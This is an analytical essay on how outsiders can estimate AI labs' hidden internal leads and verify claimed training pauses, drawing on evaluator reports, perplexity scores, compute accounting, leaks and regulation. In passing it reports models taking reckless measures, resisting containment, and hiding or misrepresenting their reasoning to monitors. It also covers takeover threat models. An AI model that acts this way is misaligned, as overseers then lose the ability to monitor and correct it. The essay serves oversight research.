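The Indian Express lists three recent unreleased models from METR's report. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR also found an unreleased model from 2022, which may be the one an Anthropic employee said matched ChatGPT half a year before ChatGPT came out.

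The names are codenames made up for METR and differ from the ones Anthropic uses internally, so outsiders can only guess which products they refer to. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR published. Model 4 is the best candidate for Mythos 5.2 because of when it finished training, and dprkay had already guessed from its high score and timing that it belonged to the Mythos line. If the match is right, Anthropic released the model between 11 days and ten weeks after training ended.

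Models 2 and 3 are harder to place. METR's graph gives Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 the same dates as two public models. dprkay infers that each pair is two checkpoints of one pretrained model, one of which Anthropic sold. The internal versions score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than the public ones. Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, so the difference equals about three weeks of progress.

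A three-week lead is short, and it would mean that some of the "unreleased" models were closely related to models customers already had. Three weeks can't be the lead for every unreleased model, though, because Anthropic's autumn hold on new frontier models suggests that the company had at least one model clearly stronger than anything it sold to the public.

### Mythos, from February to June

Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the AI Futures Notes blog. Amodei has said the company held the model back until June. If the hold ended with the release of Fable 5 on 9 June, it lasted 105 days. The essay counts Mythos itself as still unreleased in late June, because Anthropic had offered it only to selected partners.

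The public learned of the model only on 26 March, about a month after internal use began, when Fortune reported on an accidental data leak and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model. According to the company's system card, quoted in the forum post *claude mythos preview system card*, staff were meanwhile using Mythos "quite broadly", often with more freedom to act and less human supervision than earlier models had. The card also reports that in rare cases the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task.

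Anthropic continued research and training during the 105 days it kept Mythos from customers. It built Models 2, 3 and 4 over the six months before METR's report, so work on them probably began before the hold ended. At 1.9 times its old rate, the company could have made as much progress in those 105 days as it used to make in 200.

The first outside attempts to measure the lead varied widely. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post, estimated how long a task Mythos Preview could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The calculation started from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. It converted the rise in index scores into 2.86 doublings of task length:

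12 hours × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours

METR tested an early version of the model and reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It could not give a more precise figure because its tasks don't reliably measure anything longer. The two figures are compatible, but they are 2.4 doublings apart, or about seven months of earlier progress by the blog post's conversion. Even if both are correct, Mythos could have been slightly ahead of its predecessor or most of a year ahead.

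### OpenAI's mathematics papers

The unreleased model behind OpenAI's Millennium Prize proof became known through its results. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 mathematics manuscripts by the same model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, software that checks each step of an argument automatically. OpenAI's release schedule had given no indication that the company had a model better at mathematics than those it had released.

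Mathematical results are unusually good evidence of what a hidden model can do, because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model. A valid proof of an unsolved problem shows that the model had at least a certain level of ability by a certain date. OpenAI acknowledged that the manuscripts without formal proofs could contain errors, so the subset verified in Lean is more informative than the total of 722.

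The manuscripts are much weaker evidence of the size of the lead. OpenAI chose which results to publish, so they don't show how often the model failed. The company may also have run the model for far longer on each problem than any customer could afford. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by thezvi, guesses that labs use something like 10,000 times more computing power on their own models than the public does. That number is very rough, but the effect is real, so a lab could produce startling results with a model only slightly better than the one it sells. A lead in mathematics also may not carry over to work that speeds up AI research, such as designing experiments.

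### How a lead could grow unseen

In 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, described how a lab's internal lead might compound. For most of the past decade, outsiders could follow and predict AI progress fairly well because labs released their models and needed more people and chips to improve them. Recursive self-improvement could let a lab pull far ahead without the hiring and releases that outsiders watch for. Stix and colleagues worried that a model with hidden aims could influence its successors, and that a few executives could end up controlling a technology that nobody else knew about.

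The estimate depends heavily on whether progress compounds, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lab releases no models while working at a constant 1.9 times its old rate. A second lab starts at the same rate but doubles its speed every six months. The table shows each lab's progress in months of work at the old rate.

| Length of silence | Steady speed | Speed doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
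| 112 days | 7.0 months | 8.7 months |
| One year | 22.8 months | 49.3 months |

After 112 days the labs are less than two months apart, a gap no outsider could detect. After a year the second lab has made more than twice as much progress as the first. Anyone who concluded from a four-month silence that compounding matters little would badly underestimate its effect over a longer one.

METR's findings support only part of the Apollo account. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" of more autonomous research. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in that conclusion.

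### Is delaying public release the wrong kind of restraint?

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that labs and governments have been restraining AI at the wrong stage. The essay concerns the risk of a takeover, either by an AI with goals that nobody intended or by a small group using an AI that obeys them. In its simplified sequence, a lab uses a model internally to develop a stronger one, releases the stronger one, and then uses it for the next round of research. A takeover might become visible only after a release, but the model doing the research shapes its successor's goals before then, so safety tests before release would come too late.

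Delaying releases also has drawbacks. Society has less time to understand and respond to what the models can do, and fewer people have access to them, which concentrates power. Outside safety researchers have to study weaker systems. The writer tentatively recommends that labs not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. In a footnote, the writer suggests that a developer should release a model close to automating AI research to the public before using it to do so, much like the rule Brinton proposed.

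The strongest opposing argument is the risk of misuse. Criminals and hostile governments can use a public model like anyone else, whereas the limited release of Mythos gave software companies time to fix their products first. The writer concedes that an even longer delay could give defenders a lasting advantage, but a lab would need great discipline to sustain it and would lose a lot of revenue.

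The writer believes that Mythos posed little risk of a global catastrophe and that Anthropic should have released it soon after training. The writer accepts that delaying future models would probably reduce misuse in the short term, and that biological weapons may be a harder case than cyberattacks because they are harder to defend against. The effect over one to five years is less clear, because regular releases help people discover a model's dangers while they are still small, whereas a release after a long delay exposes society to a large jump in capability all at once.

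Releasing a model also helps rivals, who can use it for their own research or train on its outputs. The writer calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, but not big enough to change the conclusion. Someone who mainly fears a race between labs could reasonably give it more weight.

Neither side has much evidence about how large the effects are. The misuse argument is strongest for a delay of weeks or a few months, when defenders have specific flaws to fix. The argument for release gets stronger the longer the delay lasts and the more the lab uses the model for its own research. Mythos is a hard case because its 105-day delay included both urgent repairs and heavy internal use.

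A developer could withhold a model from the public but show it to outside researchers and officials, so that someone independent could measure its lead, as METR did with Mythos. The writer expects limited access to miss most of the benefits of a full release, because a few partners would not find everything that millions of users would, and the public would remain largely unaware of what the model could do.

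Governments have delayed releases too. The essay reports that the United States placed export controls on Claude Fable and restricted the public release of GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 came out after a 77-day gap, OpenAI's longest between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so a government hold may have partly caused one of the gaps used to set the "normal" range. If OpenAI continued its research during those weeks, its unreleased models would have moved further ahead of its public ones.

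### What public facts can support

On the day a lab releases its best model, its internal lead is roughly the progress it has made since finishing that model. An observer can therefore estimate the lead by multiplying the usual delay between finishing and releasing a model by the current speed of research. Example delays are 21 days (from dprkay's comparison of paired models), 105 days (Mythos) and 180 days (GPT-4). METR's plausible range for the speed is 1.3 to 3. The table gives the lead in months of progress at Anthropic's rate before October 2025.

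| Delay before release | Speed 1.3 | Speed 1.9 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 105 days | 4.5 | 6.6 | 10.4 |
| 180 days | 7.7 | 11.2 | 17.8 |

The largest figure is about 20 times the smallest. Most of that spread comes from the delay, since the longest delay is nearly nine times the shortest, while the speeds differ by a factor of 2.3. Despite METR's access, its assessment narrowed only the smaller uncertainty, the one about speed. A lab could reduce the uncertainty about delay with little effort by publishing the date it finished training each model.

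The GPT-4 row combines an old delay at OpenAI with a recent speed at Anthropic, so it is a generous upper estimate. All the rows probably overstate the lead somewhat, because research progress takes time to turn into a working model. An unreleased model is also not always better than the released ones, since a lab may have withheld it because it was disappointing.

A lead on benchmarks may also be smaller on real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that standard tests favour neat tasks with clear answers and that models do much worse on real ones. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the length of real tasks that AI could handle grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts predicted. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less, so his criticism may not apply to the models METR studied. Even public models are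 becoming difficult to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. An observer comparing a hidden model with a public one therefore has to allow for errors in measuring both.

A gap in releases widens the range further. If the lab in the earlier example, which releases nothing for 112 days, paused all its research on the first day, its lead is unchanged. If it kept working at the same speeds as before, its lead grows by between 4.8 and 11 months of progress, measured at the old rate. An observer with only public facts has to allow for a lead of anywhere from about one month to nearly two and a half years.

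## Fifth step: look for evidence that separates a pause from secret work

An estimate of a lab's lead doesn't show whether the lab is still extending it. A long silence doesn't show this either, because a pause and secret work would both produce one. Observers need evidence that secret work would leave behind and a pause would not, such as signs of a training run the lab said it had postponed.

Usually the search will find nothing. No employee speaks up, no regulator objects, and no evaluator reports a secret run. How much that is worth depends on how likely the search was to find something. Let d be the chance that a source of evidence would reveal a covert run during the silence, and let f be the chance that it would wrongly suggest one during a real pause. If the source turns up nothing, the likelihood ratio in favour of a pause is

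(1 − f) / (1 − d)

If f is zero, finding no sign of a covert run multiplies the odds of a pause by 10 when the source would catch 90% of such runs, but by only about 1.1 when it would catch 10%.

If the source does point to a secret run, the likelihood ratio in favour of covert work is d/f. A source can provide strong evidence of covert work even if its silence is only weak evidence of a pause. Suppose it catches one covert run in ten and raises a false alarm in one real pause in a hundred. An alarm then makes the odds of covert work ten times higher, while silence barely changes them.

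### Data centres

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips and a lot of electricity, and outsiders can see some of both. New data centres need building permits and grid connections, and satellites can photograph them. Chip makers publish their sales. These records show how much computing power a lab has but little about how the lab uses it, because the chips that train a model can also run it for customers.

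Chip purchases would look much the same during a pause as during secret work. Much of the money Anthropic has committed to chips and infrastructure is due years from now. Neither delaying one training run by six weeks nor starting it in secret would change those payments.

A firm with many customers also needs a large fleet of chips to serve them, which makes any training harder to detect. A company growing as fast as Anthropic needs more chips every month even if it trains nothing. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, so an observer could attribute nearly all of its power use to research.

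Suppose a lab has 500,000 chips and a secret run would occupy 100,000 of them. An outside observer could notice the run only by estimating the number of chips serving customers to within 100,000. Revenue is a poor guide, since prices differ between models and some users pay nothing. Anthropic's quarterly accounts may help a little. American companies usually report the cost of serving customers separately from research spending, so a real delay might appear as a dip in research costs. But 42 days is less than half a quarter, and computing costs also change for other reasons, such as Anthropic's spending on short-term computing in the third quarter. The fourth-quarter accounts will not appear until 2027.

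The service a lab gives its customers can also help distinguish a pause from secret training. A lab that stopped a large run could use the spare chips to answer customers faster, raise their usage limits or cut its prices, while a lab training in secret would have no chips to spare. Customers would notice better service within days, but it could also come from a new data centre or a more efficient model, and a lab that paused for safety reasons might give the chips to its safety researchers. Better service is therefore weak evidence of a pause, and its absence is very weak evidence against one.

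Power use would be most informative at a lab that had withdrawn all its products. If its data centres kept drawing as much electricity as before, the lab could no longer attribute that to serving customers.

Some proposals try to establish what the chips are doing. Pretraining runs thousands of chips as a single job, in which they exchange results after every step and stay close to full load for weeks. Inference for users consists of many small, separate jobs, and the load rises and falls with the time of day. Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies could use information they largely hold already to tell whether a customer is probably running large-scale training or inference, and how much computing the job has used.

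This would work better for a lab that rents its chips than for one that owns them, because no outside company holds the records when a lab owns its chips. Heim and colleagues also describe confidentiality as a critical challenge. The cloud companies may not be neutral, since Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing and own stakes in it, and Google sells competing models.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify than pretraining. The model makes many attempts at each task, and each attempt is inference, so much of the work resembles serving customers. Both of OpenAI's August restraints applied to reinforcement learning, so a method that recognised pretraining perfectly could still have missed a breach of either one.

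Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes building the check into the hardware. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would keep records of every training run, and an inspector could later check that those records accounted for the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a large untracked stock. Shavit describes parts of the design as unsolved technical problems, and the chips would need suitable firmware. The method is aimed at large runs, so it would not detect the small experiments that Anthropic says it is continuing.

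Verifying a halt to research itself would require other tools, such as search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering. Some of these are not ready, and governments might decide they don't want others.

### Leaks and whistleblowers

People inside a lab know whether a run has started, and some of them talk to reporters. In an Axios report of 24 November 2026, for example, Mills drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources. They told her that the strongest internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. They also described arguments about whether to train new models at all.

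An outsider could not have learned any of this from release dates, but it has little bearing on whether a pause is real. A lab could have finished training a powerful unreleased model before its pause began, so the model's existence is consistent with both a pause and secret work. To test a pause, an observer needs narrower facts, such as which lab started which run, on how many chips and on what date. Employees worried about safety have more reason to talk to a reporter about dangerous behaviour than about training schedules. Mills's report does mention delays to pretraining, but the source for them is an Anthropic spokesperson, so this is again the company's own claim.

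The report still gives weak support to the labs' accounts. If a lab had secretly started a training run it claimed to have postponed, that would have been a bigger story than most of what Mills published, and employees were already complaining to her that executives were out of touch with the risks. But many employees probably never see the training schedule, so her sources may not have known about a secret run. Other outlets, including Yeni Şafak, repeated the story without adding new sources, so an observer should count all the coverage as one piece of evidence.

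The value of not hearing about a secret run depends heavily on how willing people are to talk. Suppose 300 people know about one. If each has one chance in 1,000 of exposing it during a 112-day silence, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%

The absence of a leak then raises the odds of a pause by a factor of about 1.35. If each person has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking, the chance of exposure is 95% and the factor is about 20. Nobody knows which figure is closer to right. The number of people who spoke to Axios suggests that AI employees are fairly willing to talk, but describing a general fear is less risky for them than revealing a particular run.

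Leaks also take time. The leak that revealed Mythos came a month after Anthropic began using the model, so the company's training delay could end before a leak contradicted it.

A leak can also support a lab's claim that it paused. For example, an engineer might tell a reporter that Anthropic's pretraining team had been ready to start in November but managers had told it to wait. Unlike the absence of leaks, that would counter the suspicion that the company had relabelled a natural gap as a pause.

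The law protects some of the people who might speak up. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, these protections cover staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining engineer who noticed a run starting early might not be covered. New York's RAISE Act had no equivalent protections as of the paper's January 2026 analysis. Breaking a voluntary promise to pause is also not obviously a safety incident, so employees would have to judge whether the law applied before deciding whether to risk reporting it.

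### What labs must report to governments

California's and New York's laws have nearly identical rules on internal use. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must review those assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also requires large developers to register and to renew their entries every two years. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

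The EU's rules are more open to interpretation. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and its exemption for scientific research is narrow, so *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* concludes that the Act probably covers most internal use. The Act's code of practice requires developers to reassess a model when its abilities change materially, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model.

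The Act also requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a set threshold of training computation. A company usually knows this before training ends, so the rule could reveal a large run early. It is less clear whether the rule applies to a model that the company never intends to sell.

The paper identifies three gaps in these laws, and each of them limits what the reports can reveal about a pause.

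The first is unclear scope. Neither state law defines "extensively", so a developer has to decide for itself when a model in development counts as being in regular use. The quarterly summaries cover the risks of using models, and a model halfway through pretraining isn't in use, so a lab that had secretly started a run could file an accurate summary without mentioning it.

The second gap is timing, because internal models can change daily while the reports arrive on a fixed schedule. The paper gives the example of a model that a company assesses in January and fine-tunes daily throughout February. By March the model might be substantially different, but the company would have had no duty to report this if it judged each change too small to matter. A 112-day silence would include at least one quarterly deadline, but a six-week delay could fall entirely between two.

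Third, officials know only what the labs tell them. The state laws call for summaries but give officials no independent way to check them against test results or logs. In Europe, detailed reports on a model's abilities are due only when a developer puts the model on the market. The paper also describes a circular problem in which regulators can demand records only from companies they already know to ask. This problem matters less for OpenAI and Anthropic than for an unknown developer, because officials know who they are.

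These reports would change the odds very little. The public doesn't see the summaries, and even an official who read all of them would mostly learn about models the lab had already finished. An incident report could matter more. OpenAI's September pause followed an incident during a training run, and a similar report from a lab that claimed to have stopped training would be strong evidence against that claim.

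A lawsuit can uncover more than routine reporting. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. If the case proceeds, the state can seek internal documents and question employees under oath. That usually takes months or years, so it could help show whether OpenAI's past pauses were real but not whether the company is pausing now.

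### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November OpenAI published its perplexity scores from GPT-3.5 onwards, which are more direct evidence about training. Pachocki (2026) used them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to support his proposal for shared limits, although he acknowledged that publishing them would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate perplexity. The tester gives the model a text and records the probability it assigns to each token (a word or a piece of one) that actually comes next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

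log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 40%, the three terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.0. A perfect predictor would score zero, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and e raised to the negative of the log-perplexity is the probability that the model typically assigned to the correct token.

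| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.82 | 2.3 | 44% |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

OpenAI associates these small differences in score with large changes in ability. Hindustan Times reports that models began consistently solving long-standing open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI computes the scores on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of the training data.

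Flat scores could support a lab's claim to have paused pretraining. If a lab published the score of every model it pretrained, released or not, its best score would stay the same during a real pause, while a successful secret run would lower it. OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased internal model, so it can show progress that a list of releases would miss. A much better score published later could also contradict a lab's claim to have paused.

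However, OpenAI's series has been nearly flat before, when the company wasn't pausing. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored nearly the same, though they were released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception and scored better. OpenAI improved its models greatly in that period, mainly through reinforcement learning and the shift to reasoning models. If OpenAI had claimed in 2025 that it stopped pretraining stronger models in 2023, most of the chart would have seemed to confirm it.

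The score misses gains from reinforcement learning, so it also would not have helped check OpenAI's August restraints. It would be much better suited to checking Anthropic's delay, which concerns pretraining, but Anthropic has not published a series. Mowshowitz has called on the company to publish one, and suggests that securities law may prevent it from doing so until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share offering ends.

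A flat line could also mean that a lab was approaching the limit of how well text can be predicted. Some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how much. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki's warning that progress on the score will appear to slow as models near that limit, even though each small gain will then represent a larger improvement in ability.

There are also doubts about the calculation. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder predictions, which changes the average even if the model is no better. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI has admitted that its test set is small.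 The chart also dates models by their release or evaluation, so it doesn't show when OpenAI trained them.

Even a perfect calculation would not prove a pause, because OpenAI chooses which models to include and keeps the test data private. Microsoft took a first step towards an outside comparison by running its own MAI-2 Base model on the same test set, with OpenAI's permission. It got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, does not consider scores from different labs directly comparable, and Mowshowitz quotes his suggestion that labs may need to measure prediction per byte of text instead.

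Microsoft's test does not confirm OpenAI's own scores. An independent body could check those scores by running OpenAI's models on data the company had never seen. But it would be testing only the models OpenAI handed over, so it could not show whether OpenAI had another model, which is what a pause claim is about.

Suppose a real pause always produces a flat series, and a lab training in secret would publish one 90% of the time because it chooses what goes into the chart. A flat series then improves the odds of a pause by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If outside checks cut that 90% to 20%, the same flat series would improve the odds by a factor of 5.

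### Evaluators inside the labs

Evaluators who work inside a lab could see runs that it doesn't announce. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the general case for embedding them. Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release, when the lab might already have been using it internally for months. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model is even less useful for checking a pause, because it can't show whether the lab is training another.

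Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and Altman pledged to match him, promising evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. By early December, Anthropic was closer than OpenAI to meeting that standard.

Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says it can't publish everything that bears on safety because some details, including those about computing and training, are commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see the evidence instead and share their conclusions.

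*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes a six-person METR team with company hardware and desks at Anthropic. The team's access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over the publication of its risk analysis. This arrangement is strong on paper, but Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each member of the team. Anthropic also heavily redacted METR's separate study of research speed, which shows that evaluators can be free to publish a conclusion but not the evidence for it.

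OpenAI's programme is narrower, and the four organisations have different terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Length of the work and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring systems is planned | Access to checkpoints, training records and monitoring records for that run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
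| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests, which it runs after pretraining | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI described METR's work as "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had said that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to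 speak to staff not on the approved list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

Some of the terms are better than critics suggest. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the pilot. By Grossman and Milgrom's argument, the right makes a refusal more revealing.

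None of the four assignments includes confirming that OpenAI has kept to a pause. METR may come closest, because it can examine checkpoints from the largest reinforcement learning run, which may be the one OpenAI held until 28 August. If the checkpoints carry reliable dates, METR could tell when that run started and whether it stopped, but not whether OpenAI had started a different run.

To confirm that a run has not started, evaluators would need to account for all of the lab's computing. They would begin with a complete list of the chips the lab owns or rents. They could then compare that list with records from the software that assigns jobs to chips, to see how much computing is unexplained.

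The lab with 500,000 chips would have 21 million chip-days over a 42-day delay. If its records show 11.5 million for serving customers, 6 million for research and 2.5 million during which chips were idle or under repair, 1 million are unexplained. A run on 100,000 chips lasting the whole delay would have used 4.2 million, so it can't be in the unexplained part, but a run on about 24,000 chips could be. The 6 million chip-days of research are more than enough for a flagship run, so the evaluators would also need to open the largest research jobs and look at the code and checkpoints.

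Evaluators would also need permission to publish a sentence such as "no pretraining run larger than this size began before 1 January". Anthropic could hardly object on grounds of commercial secrecy, because the sentence would reveal almost nothing that Amodei hasn't already announced. If evaluators had the necessary access and Anthropic refused to let them publish it, that would be a much worse sign than its redaction of METR's data.

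The statement would show that the run had not started, but not that Anthropic had planned to start it in November. To establish the planned date, evaluators would need planning documents written before the delay, such as chip reservations and staff schedules. The statement would also cover only large runs, so it could miss covert research on methods that a lab would use later.

The staff must also be able to do the work. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site in total and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, even though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. Accounting for a company's chips is more routine than interpreting the behaviour of hundreds of agents, and a small team could probably do it if the lab kept good records.

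### Ranking the evidence

An observer can multiply the factors for several kinds of evidence, as long as they wouldn't miss a run for the same reason. Suppose nobody leaks word of a secret run (a factor of 2), METR's team at Anthropic reports that it has seen no sign of one (2.5) and a published perplexity series stays flat (1.1). The combined factor is 5.5. The suspicious observer from the earlier example, who thought covert work four times as likely as a pause, would now put the chance of a pause at 58%. A trusting observer who began with the opposite odds would put it at 96%. Silence alone could not lead both observers to think a pause more likely than covert work.

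The table ranks the evidence by how much a clean result should raise the odds of a pause during a 112-day silence. The chances of detection are rough guesses because nobody has measured them, and the ranking is more reliable than the numbers.

| Evidence | If the pause is real | If the lab is training in secret | Chance of revealing a secret run | Effect of a clean result on the odds of a pause |
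|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with complete computing records and access to the largest jobs (not announced at either lab) | The records account for nearly all the chips | A large block of computing has no explanation, or a large job turns out to be the run | 90% | × 10 |
| METR's present access at Anthropic | The team sees no sign of the run | Someone on the team probably sees code, data or messages about it | 60% | × 2.5 |
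| Cloud companies classifying their customers' jobs (proposed) | Mostly inference and small experiments | One very large training job | 50% | × 2 |
| Leaks and whistleblowers | No credible leak, or one that confirms the delay | Someone may talk, perhaps after the delay is over | 50% | × 2 |
| The four assessors at OpenAI | They report on the models and runs they were given | The same, unless they come across another run by chance | 20% | × 1.25 |
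| Published perplexity scores | The best score stays flat | Flat if the lab leaves out the new model | 10% | × 1.1 |
| Quarterly reports to states | Risks of finished models in use | The same, unless an incident occurs during the run | 10% | × 1.1 |
| Chip purchases and power use | Both keep growing to serve customers | Both keep growing | 5% | × 1.05 |
| A gap in releases | Silence | Silence | 0% | × 1 |

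## Applying the steps to a state programme

All five steps rely on things a company does because it has customers, investors or a public reputation. A government that trains AI models for its own intelligence or military work has no customers waiting for the next model, so each step provides much less evidence about its programme.

Anthropic announced its training delay, so outsiders at least had a claim to test. A government does not have to admit that it has a programme at all. If the programme has never released a model, observers also cannot tell whether a silence is unusually long, because there is no normal interval between releases to compare it with.

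A state also loses little by going silent. In the earlier payoff example, a company that went dark and secretly kept researching netted 7, because lost sales reduced the 10 it gained from being believed. A state has no sales to lose, so a false pause would earn it the full 10. It also has no investors to reassure, and officials can classify its budget.

Without releases, an observer also has no usual release delay from which to estimate an internal lead. The observer can set only an upper limit, based on how many chips the state has.

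Evidence from insiders is also weaker. Outside evaluators work inside a secret programme only if the government invites them, and staff who talk can go to prison. Suppose 300 people know of a secret run and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it during a 112-day silence. That chance is a tenth of the lower figure used earlier for company staff. The chance that anyone exposes the run is then about 3%, so hearing nothing multiplies the odds of a pause by only 1.03.

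Silence is about equally likely whether a state programme is active, has stopped or never existed. Suppose that in any 112 days an active programme has a 98% chance of revealing nothing, a stopped one 99%, and a nonexistent one 100%. The likelihood ratio between any two of these explanations is then at most about 1.02. Even ten years of silence would favour "never existed" over "active" by only about two to one.

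### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

A halt in publication has occasionally revealed a state programme, most famously in 1942. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had co-discovered the spontaneous fission of uranium in 1940, served as an air force lieutenant during the war and followed uranium research in his spare moments. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign journals had stopped carrying articles on the subject, which had appeared regularly before the war. He concluded that other countries had classified the work and were building an atomic bomb.

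Flyorov wrote to several scientists and officials, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that if the West built a bomb first, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work.

He was right about the American project, and the silence was deliberate. The physicist Leo Szilard had been urging colleagues since early 1939 to keep fission results from Germany, and American journals began withholding papers in 1940. APS News (2024), the newsletter of the American Physical Society, describes a 1946 statement that the US Army wished to relax the wartime secrecy rules and release useful research.

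Flyorov could infer a secret programme from silence because nuclear physicists had been publishing freely. Suppose such a field falls silent 90% of the time when a secret programme absorbs it, and 2% of the time when research continues as normal. Silence is then 45 times as likely under a secret programme as under normal research.

But there was a third possibility, that American physicists had moved to other war work such as radar. If such a move would silence the field half the time, the silence favours a bomb project over this explanation by only 1.8 to 1. Soviet nuclear research did stop in 1941 because most physicists were doing war work, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. An American who noticed Soviet fission papers disappearing that year and inferred a Soviet bomb project would have been wrong.

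Flyorov may have had another clue, because no American had responded to his 1940 discovery. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, repeats a second-hand claim that the silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb. The blog also suggests a simpler reason, that the Soviet Union then had a non-aggression pact with Nazi Germany.

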